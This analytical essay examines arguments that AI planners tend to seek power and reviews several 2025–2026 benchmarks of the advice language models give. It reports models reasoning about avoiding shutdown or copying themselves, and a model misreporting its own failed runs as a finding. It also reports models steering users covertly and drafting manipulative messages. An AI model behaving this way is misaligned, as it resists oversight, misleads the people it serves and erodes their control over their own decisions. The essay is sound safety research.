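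Suppose a short, safe plan has a 1% chance of working, and adding steps to seize resources raises this to 50%. Each extra bit halves the weight of a continuation but doubles the number of possible continuations, so all the continuations of a given length together weigh as much as the original plan. The dangerous ones therefore outweigh the original only if more than 2% of all continuations describe a working way to seize resources. Bensinger does not give this calculation. In the online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader had a similar doubt and guessed that the argument relied on lethal plans having more slight variations that also work, but nobody has counted these variations.

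The weights also depend on the formal language used. If safe plans are ten bits shorter in one language than in another, their weight changes by a factor of about 1,000. Bensinger allows any existing formal language, so dangerous plans would need a majority large enough to hold despite such changes.

### A hundred plans from an oracle

An earlier forum post, Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, applies the same idea to advice. It paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, who thinks that most possible plans do not work, and that most of those that do work involve something that pursues goals and acquires resources. He adds that most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values, because those values take a lot of information to specify. Many people, he thinks, instead imagine that they could ask an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer and find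 about half of them reasonable. On this view, the difficulty lies in the search for a good plan, whether or not the system that searches can act.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the argument has the same structure if one replaces "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", where it clearly fails, or with "take over the galaxy", where it may well succeed. The argument therefore does not show where between these tasks the danger begins. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Another reader of the dialogue suggested that the danger may depend on how isolated a task is from the real world as well as how hard it is, and a mathematical proof is very isolated.

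The form of the answer matters for a similar reason. If an oracle can only specify a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture that seizes power would have to contain something like tiny robots that take over research. Such plans are possible but very complicated, and most bad answers would just kill the patient. If the oracle instead writes a program for a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anybody, and gaining more is a smaller step. A written plan for an organisation falls between the two, depending on how much it can ask people to do.

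Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different problem: the world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan for a very hard task, because the number of contingencies grows too fast. An oracle would have to report failure, ask for new observations at each step, or write a plan that includes building and running another reasoning system. People would start that last kind of plan, but an AI would make most of the later decisions. The result would again be an agent that acts, as in the situation the power-seeking theorems originally described. Soares allows that some tasks may not need such an agent. For example, he says very fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

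### Most plans and most goals

Turner's reply to Bensinger, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, gives the name *success-conditioned convergence* to the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

In the three-outcome example, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, going right is best for four of the six goals. But if a company will accept only L, every successful plan goes left, and the other goals make no difference. If it will accept any of the three outcomes, three plans succeed and two of them go right. Whether the company receives one of those two depends on how the adviser chooses.

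The two claims are easy to confuse, and Turner admits being slow to see the difference. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, one reader doubted that it mattered whether bad plans outnumber good ones by 100 to one or by $10^{50}$ to one. Turner answered that $10^{50}$ might be too small, citing an earlier result that instrumental convergence grows exponentially stronger with the complexity of the environment. That result counts an agent's possible objectives, not the plans the reader had asked about.

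Turner's main objection is that "most plans" has no meaning until someone chooses a distribution over plans, and that choosing one means making an assumption about the planner. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both choose from the same set. Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean everything that affects which plans an AI settles on, including its goals, search methods and filters.

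What the world does fix is how much success a safe plan costs. Turner calls this cost the *alignment tax*, and for a planner that cares only about success it can be written as

$$\text{tax}=\max_{p}\,s(p)\;-\;\max_{p\ \text{safe}}\,s(p).$$

If the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of working and the best safe plan has an 80% chance, requiring safety lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. A planner with a reliable safety constraint would still choose the safe plan, but one that maximizes success would not. The task itself is dangerous, regardless of who plans it, only if no safe plan could work. Turner's example of such a task is torturing everyone forever.

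Turner leaves room for a weaker conjecture that optimizing hard for success will by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. But the number of dangerous plans alone would not have this effect on a planner that always picks the plan most likely to succeed. Suppose that 990 dangerous plans each have an 80% chance of working and that one safe plan has a 90% chance. The success-maximizer picks the safe plan however many dangerous ones there are, because its choice depends only on which plan is best. Bensinger's second premise bears on both this planner and one that draws plans at random, but the claim about the "vast majority" of plans bears only on the random planner.

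Bensinger, writing for MIRI, also considers the planner. He says that safety requires machinery that samples from a much narrower space of plans, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which planners developers are likely to produce. Counting plans cannot settle that question without evidence about training.

### A thousand successful plans

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. (Its figures are illustrative and not from the literature.) Suppose that exactly 1,000 plans would achieve some hard goal, and that 990 of them are dangerous. A planner that picks uniformly at random chooses a dangerous plan 99% of the time. If it instead gives each safe plan k times the weight of each dangerous one, the probability of a safe choice is

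$$\Pr(\text{safe})=\frac{10k}{10k+990}=\frac{k}{k+99}.$$

| Weight of a safe plan relative to a dangerous one | Probability that the chosen plan is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

All five planners face the same set of plans. A weight of 1,000 corresponds to safe plans being only ten bits shorter in the planner's own language. A planner would have the same weighting if it kept every safe plan it considered but only one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones. The weights can just as easily favour dangerous plans, for example if developers reward speed and the safe plans are slow.

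No power-seeking theorem supplies these weights. The 2021 theorems are based on counting goals, and here there is only one. If success is all that matters, the 1,000 plans are tied, and the theorems do not determine how a planner breaks ties.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers does not supply the weights either, because it assumes a uniform choice among the acceptable options. Their conjecture about unequal weights does not cover this planner when it gives safe plans 1,000 times the weight, because the planner then favours the smaller set.

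Which plans succeed also depends on who carries them out. Bensinger's button carries out every step automatically, but people can refuse. Suppose that 900 of the 990 dangerous plans are openly monstrous and that people refuse all of those. The refused plans no longer achieve the goal, which leaves 90 dangerous plans and ten safe ones. The chance that a uniform draw is dangerous falls from 99% to 90%, but people would agree to carry out all the dangerous plans that remain.

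### Gas in two containers

Turner's point that the planner always matters is correct, but it may not matter much in practice, as a reader of the essay argued with an analogy. Two containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and someone closes the door. Almost no arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side, which is a good first explanation of why the person will not end up with such an arrangement. In principle, a device could track every particle and open and close the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction, but an explanation of an ordinary door doesn't need to mention this.

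The reader objected that Turner had shown only that a planner could favour safe plans, which is a weak answer if nearly all successful plans are lethal. The reader was not claiming that AI planners are like the gas. Turner replied that it is still wrong to attribute the danger to the space of plans rather than to the way a process draws from it, and that how much the planner matters depends on the alignment tax.

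The count works for gas for two reasons. First, when there are many particles, almost all arrangements are nearly even. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, more than 55% of 100 particles end up on the same side about 27% of the time. With 10,000 particles, this happens less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts, so a process would have to favour uneven arrangements by an enormous factor to make them likely. Second, the person closing the door does not look at the particles, so their timing does not depend on the arrangement.

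The second reason is harder to apply to planning, because a planner examines plans and selects among them. Language models already overcome similarly enormous odds when they write English on request, since only a tiny share of all strings of 100 letters and spaces are English. But they learned to do this from a vast number of examples, and there are no examples of safe plans for copying a brain. Selecting plans only for success also doesn't particularly favour safe ones.

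Published guesses about how lopsided the count is differ widely. The reader of Raemon's dialogue who questioned the importance of the ratio thought that finding a good plan would probably take between 1,000 and 100,000 bits of selection. Even 1,000 bits corresponds to one good plan in about $10^{301}$. In the thousand-plan example, fewer than seven bits are enough for even odds of a safe plan.

Much of the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* concerns what training favours. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that training does not pick at random among all the networks that perform well, and that humans are also a product of layered search processes whose plans do not look random. Others replied that training still samples from the networks that perform well, only with a different bias. Pope answered that any process fits this description, so an argument for disaster has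 to specify the bias and how it differs from the human one. One participant suggested replacing the assumption of a random draw with the claim that human plans have special features from biology and culture that neural networks will lack. Another replied that language models learn from human writing and so acquire much of the same structure.

This exchange is closer to the real disagreement than the random draw is. In a separate comment, Turner similarly wrote that counting arguments are invalid unless they discuss the "neural net prior", meaning which networks training tends to produce. Bensinger replied to the point about human writing that a system can model humans without resembling one, just as a weather model does not resemble a cloud. This is true, but it shows only that imitation does not guarantee human-like plans, while the argument depends on such plans being unlikely.

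Experiments could help decide whether the gas analogy holds. In a small simulated world, researchers could list every successful plan, calculate the share that are dangerous, and compare it with the share among plans that trained planners choose. They could then change the training data, the scoring or the instructions. If the count is the main explanation, the planners' dangerous share should stay close to the share among all successful plans despite these changes, and it should rise as the tasks become harder and fewer safe plans succeed. If it varies a lot between planners, the planner explains more than the count does. Small worlds cannot settle what would happen in a task like copying a brain, but a trend across tasks of increasing difficulty would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

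### Judging many proposed plans

Suppose the count is right and the oracle draws uniformly from a very large collection of successful plans, 99% of them dangerous. A reader who asks for 100 plans should expect one safe plan and has a 37% chance of getting none. On average, the reader would have to read 100 plans to find a safe one. One participant in Raemon's dialogue imagined spending ten hours on each plan, and at that rate the search would take about half a year of full-time work. If only one plan in a hundred million were good, the same participant estimated that the search would take around 100,000 years.

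Accuracy is a bigger problem than time. The table assumes that the reviewer approves every safe plan and sometimes misses a dangerous one. (These calculations are not from the literature.)

| Dangerous plans that the reviewer misses | Approved plans that are safe, uniform draw | Approved plans that are safe, safe plans weighted 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 99.5% |
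| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.99% |

When a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous plans reviews plans from the uniform draw, five out of six of the plans they approve are still dangerous. If they refused only 13.6% of dangerous plans, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, about 99% of the approved plans would be dangerous. The same reviewer's approval is much stronger evidence that a plan is safe when the planner already favours safe plans.

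Even a very accurate reviewer will approve mostly harmful plans if harmful plans vastly outnumber good ones. A reader of Raemon's dialogue considered someone who mistakes a harmful plan for a good one once in a million times. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, that person approves 10,000 good plans for each harmful one, but if there are $10^{50}$, they approve $10^{44}$ harmful plans for each good one.

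Checking a plan twice or combining several sources of information helps only if the checks fail on different plans. If two reviewers each miss one dangerous plan in 20, independently of each other, adding the second reviewer raises the safe share in the uniform case from 17% to 80%. If they miss the same plans, the second reviewer adds nothing. Shared mistakes are likely when the danger lies in an effect that neither reviewer understands.

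Another proposal from the comments is to train a model to imitate the reviewers' judgments and then use it to guide the search. Training can begin before anyone finds a perfect plan, because reviewers can say which of two bad plans is better. Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from comparisons like these. Critics answered that comparisons may not be enough when good plans are extremely rare and take hours to judge. The search would also favour any dangerous plan that the model wrongly rates as safe. Raemon has the same worry about training an oracle to give only plans that seem reasonable, since some of those plans will be deceptive.

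## Evidence from plans that current models write

The theorems describe the best plan for a goal, but people get their advice from trained language models, which may plan badly or write nearly the same plan for very different goals. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for power-seeking in what these models recommend. None of them counts goals the way the theorems do, so their results are only indirect evidence about the theorems.

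### What remains without optimality

Turner and colleagues treated optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents and left learned policies to future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) made an early attempt to address learned policies in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They suppose that training gives an agent some goal, though not necessarily the one its trainers reward. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. An agent that learned to reach the end runs past the coin if someone moves it.

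Their theorem puts the agent in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down. The agent cannot get back from there to any state it saw in training, so reshuffling the rewards among the unfamiliar states produces goals that fit the training record equally well. Suppose that the agent could return again and again to any of n of these states, and that the discount rate is high enough. Each of the n states then offers a swap that makes shutdown worse than staying on, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem shutdown is best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit. In their model the shutdown state pays its reward only once. With that change, the three-outcome example has n = 2 for any γ above 1/2, so going left is best for at most a third of the goals. (The paper does not work through this case.)

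The result allows for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, but assumes that it pursues that goal optimally. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it, which they list as a simplification. That assumption is doubtful for a language model. A model that has learned from thousands of business plans will probably judge a new one by its resemblance to them, and most reshuffled goals ignore such resemblances.

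Retargetability can replace optimality, so the important questions about trained advisers are how well they plan and how much their plans change with the request.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested the first of these on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

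Planning was among the models' weaker areas. Hong and colleagues found that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Employees are not optimal planners either, so these scores do not measure the distance from an optimal policy. The kind of mistake models make matters more for this question than their scores. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) tests planning in a small simulated world, where models generally interpreted missions of ten or more steps correctly but left out required actions. In one case, the missing action was fetching a red key to open the door in front of the target. Getting a key is a typical instrumental goal, since a key is useful only for what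 it makes possible. If models make the same mistake in larger plans, they will recommend gaining options less often than an optimal adviser would, and they could recommend it more often as they improve.

### Plans that gain power for the user

The largest study of requests about power is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026). It tested 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, on 576 requests for help that would shift power. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace the person above them. Another 192 requests would shift no power but were of kinds that models tend to refuse. An automated judge counted a reply as a refusal if nothing significant in it advanced the request's aim.

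| What the request would do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Another party loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from another party | 23.6% |
| Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models. In a check on 60 replies, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 88% of the time.

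Models thus help with roughly three quarters of requests to take power from someone else. But these users already wanted power, and the theorems are about power-seeking in plans for goals that do not mention power. The refusal rate also does not measure what the plans contain. If a user wants a promotion, advice to learn a new skill and advice to undermine a colleague both count as help. The requests never specify any means, so scoring the same replies for the means they recommend could show which ones the models choose. Martorell and colleagues also switched reasoning off and allowed only one message per conversation, so the plans may be simpler than the ones users normally get.

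Tests of models as political and military advisers come closer to scoring the recommendation itself. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios in which a model picks one of two or three courses of action for a country. They swapped the countries to produce 66,473 questions. In one group of scenarios, the model can recommend that a state preserve the balance of power or do something else, such as maximize its own power.

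The seven models differed most over escalation and intervention. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. All seven models are now old, and a choice from a short list does not show what plan a model would have written on its own.

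*AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian tendencies with psychological questionnaires, decisions in described situations and practical tasks. All 17 models showed substantial tendencies, and a simple authoritarian instruction from the system's operator greatly amplified them in all but two. This differs from the power-seeking in the theorems, because a model with such tendencies would recommend strong authority even where it does nothing for the user's goal, which an optimal adviser would not do.

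### Plans that gain power for the AI

There is much less evidence about advice that benefits the adviser. The benchmark InstrumentalEval has 76 tasks that check a model's answers for reasoning about matters such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. These tasks concern what the model itself would do, not what it would recommend to someone else.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same tasks to 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. After the model was trained on example answers, 25.0% of its responses showed such reasoning. The share rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. The tasks never changed, so the roughly fourfold difference came from the planner, as Turner's side of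 the dispute about counting plans would expect. But the two AI judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% near the peak, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

To test whether models favour other AIs, Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user was an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of request that shifts power and rose by about 40% for other requests. Models were therefore more reluctant to help an AI gain power than to help a person do so, at least when the AI identified itself.

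Neither study examines the way an adviser would most plausibly gain power, which is by writing plans that keep people coming back to it.

### Users who lose control of their own decisions

A plan can increase a user's options while someone else in effect chooses among them. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied this with six models and 220 contested questions, on subjects from public policy to software engineering. They first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it for advice twice, once as a user who leaned towards the model's side and once as a user who leaned the other way. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favour the model's side. If $s_1$ is the score when the user agrees with the model and $s_2$ the score when the user disagrees, the two quantities of interest are

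$$m=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2},\qquad d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}.$$

m measures how strongly the reply favors the model's own side, and d measures how far the reply follows the user. For example, scores of 3 and −1 give m = 1 and d = 2.

When the researchers asked only for the best argument for a given side, the models averaged d = 3.87 with m close to zero, so all of them could argue for that side without favoring their own. They favored their own side again when asked for advice. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 and Ministral mostly went along with the user, Grok 4.6 favored its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. All six favored their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy.

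Pradhan and colleagues also posed each question as a decision that someone else might face. Models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with them, and in 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, nothing indicated to the user that the model favoured a side. The researchers have no human ratings to check their judges against, and they used one prompt template for each kind of request. They also measured only the advice, which people often follow only in part.

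*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what users do with AI advice in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. An AI classifier rated each conversation for the risk that the user would end up with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

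About 270 conversations in the sample (0.018%) showed signs that a user had taken an action that did not reflect their own values. Some users had sent a message that the AI drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to a chat to report regret. On a test set, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, since some of these people might otherwise have relied on a friend or a horoscope for the same decisions.

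Users also gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave higher scores to the riskier answers too. Developers who train AI advisers on approval may therefore reward them for taking over users' decisions, even if nobody intends it.

People can lose control even when the model has no goals of its own. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the official justifications of Romanian bills. It points out that a model's invented facts are most likely to influence legislators who have no time to check them.

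Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern that combines all three kinds of change. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, the AI wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, told them when to send them, and advised them on psychological manipulation. Users sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for more. If the tactics worked, users gained influence over the other person. They also gave up the choice of what to say, and the AI became involved in every later step.

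### Whether any study varies the goal

The next table compares the studies with the theorems' own design, which holds the situation fixed and varies only the goal.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | What the score records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martorell and colleagues | the aim of the request | nationalities, language, human or AI user | refusal |
| Jensen and colleagues | the scenario | the countries involved | the recommended course of action |
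| Alparslan and colleagues | the tasks | the stage of training | reasoning about the AI's own power |
| Pradhan and colleagues | the question | the side the user leans towards | the side the reply favours |
| Sharma and colleagues | nothing | whatever users brought up | the risk of losing control |

Pradhan and colleagues' design comes closest to testing the theorems' prediction about advice, because d measures how far a change in the user moves the advice, which is similar to what retargetability requires. But the change is in the user's lean, which is different from a goal. A programmer who leans towards one technology has an opinion about how to reach a goal, and a good adviser may reject that opinion to serve the goal. There is also no reason to expect one side of these questions to leave more options open than the other. None of the five studies tests the prediction.

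### A direct test

A direct test could use the three-outcome example with little change. The design and figures given here are not from the literature. Researchers would write 200 scenarios in which an organisation can either settle the outcome at once or take a step that leaves two other outcomes open. For each scenario, they would write six requests that differ only in how the organisation ranks the outcomes. For example, a merger might be ideal, a sale acceptable and closure a failure. The requests would not mention power or flexibility, and each would start a new conversation. The first step of each plan would show whether it settles the outcome or leaves two open, so no judge would have to decide whether the plan "seeks power".

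The overall share of plans that go right would not be enough, because very different advisers can produce the same share.

| Adviser | Goes right when L is best | Goes right when R1 or R2 is best | Goes right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the goal perfectly | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Picks an outcome at random and plans a way to it | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always keeps options open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
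| Cannot plan beyond the room | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The requests that rank L first are the most informative, because any plan for them that goes right gains options the goal does not need. With 200 scenarios, there would be 400 plans for these requests. If 10% of those plans went right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, or somewhat more if plans for the same scenario resemble each other.

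Language models may also favour particular outcomes, such as a company surviving. Researchers could detect this by reversing the structure in half of the scenarios, so that closing leaves two outcomes open and continuing to trade leads to only one. In those scenarios, a model that favours keeping more outcomes open would tend to recommend closing, while one that favours survival would still recommend trading.

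The same scenarios could compare advising with acting. In one condition the model would take the steps itself, in a second a program would carry out its written plan exactly, and in a third people would receive the plan and decide what to do. For an optimal planner, the first two conditions should give identical results. For real models the results may well differ, given that Pradhan and colleagues found less deference to the user's view when the user faced the decision personally. Existing research often omits this comparison. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a staff officer asking a model how to deter Russia, but in the simulations it describes, eight models play the nations.

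The condition with people needs a second group that gets no advice, to show what participants would do by habit. Researchers could pay participants according to how well the outcome meets an assigned goal. To measure control over decisions, some participants would rank the outcomes by their own preferences before seeing the plan, instead of being assigned a goal. The advice probably displaced their judgment if they knew all the facts in advance but still ended up with an outcome they had ranked lower, and if this happened less often in the group without advice.

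The scenarios could also test for gains to the AI. After writing a complete contingency plan, the model could recommend paying a small fee to consult it further. The consultation would add nothing in these scenarios, so the best plan never includes it. However, chat models often offer more help by default, so a separate version should offer a human consultant at the same price. A model would be favouring its own influence only if it recommended itself more often than it recommended the human.

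Researchers could then make the route to R1 and R2 longer, with more keys to fetch on the way. If lack of skill currently limits the tendency, weaker models should stop recommending that route as it gets longer, even for goals that need it, while stronger models should keep recommending it at greater lengths.
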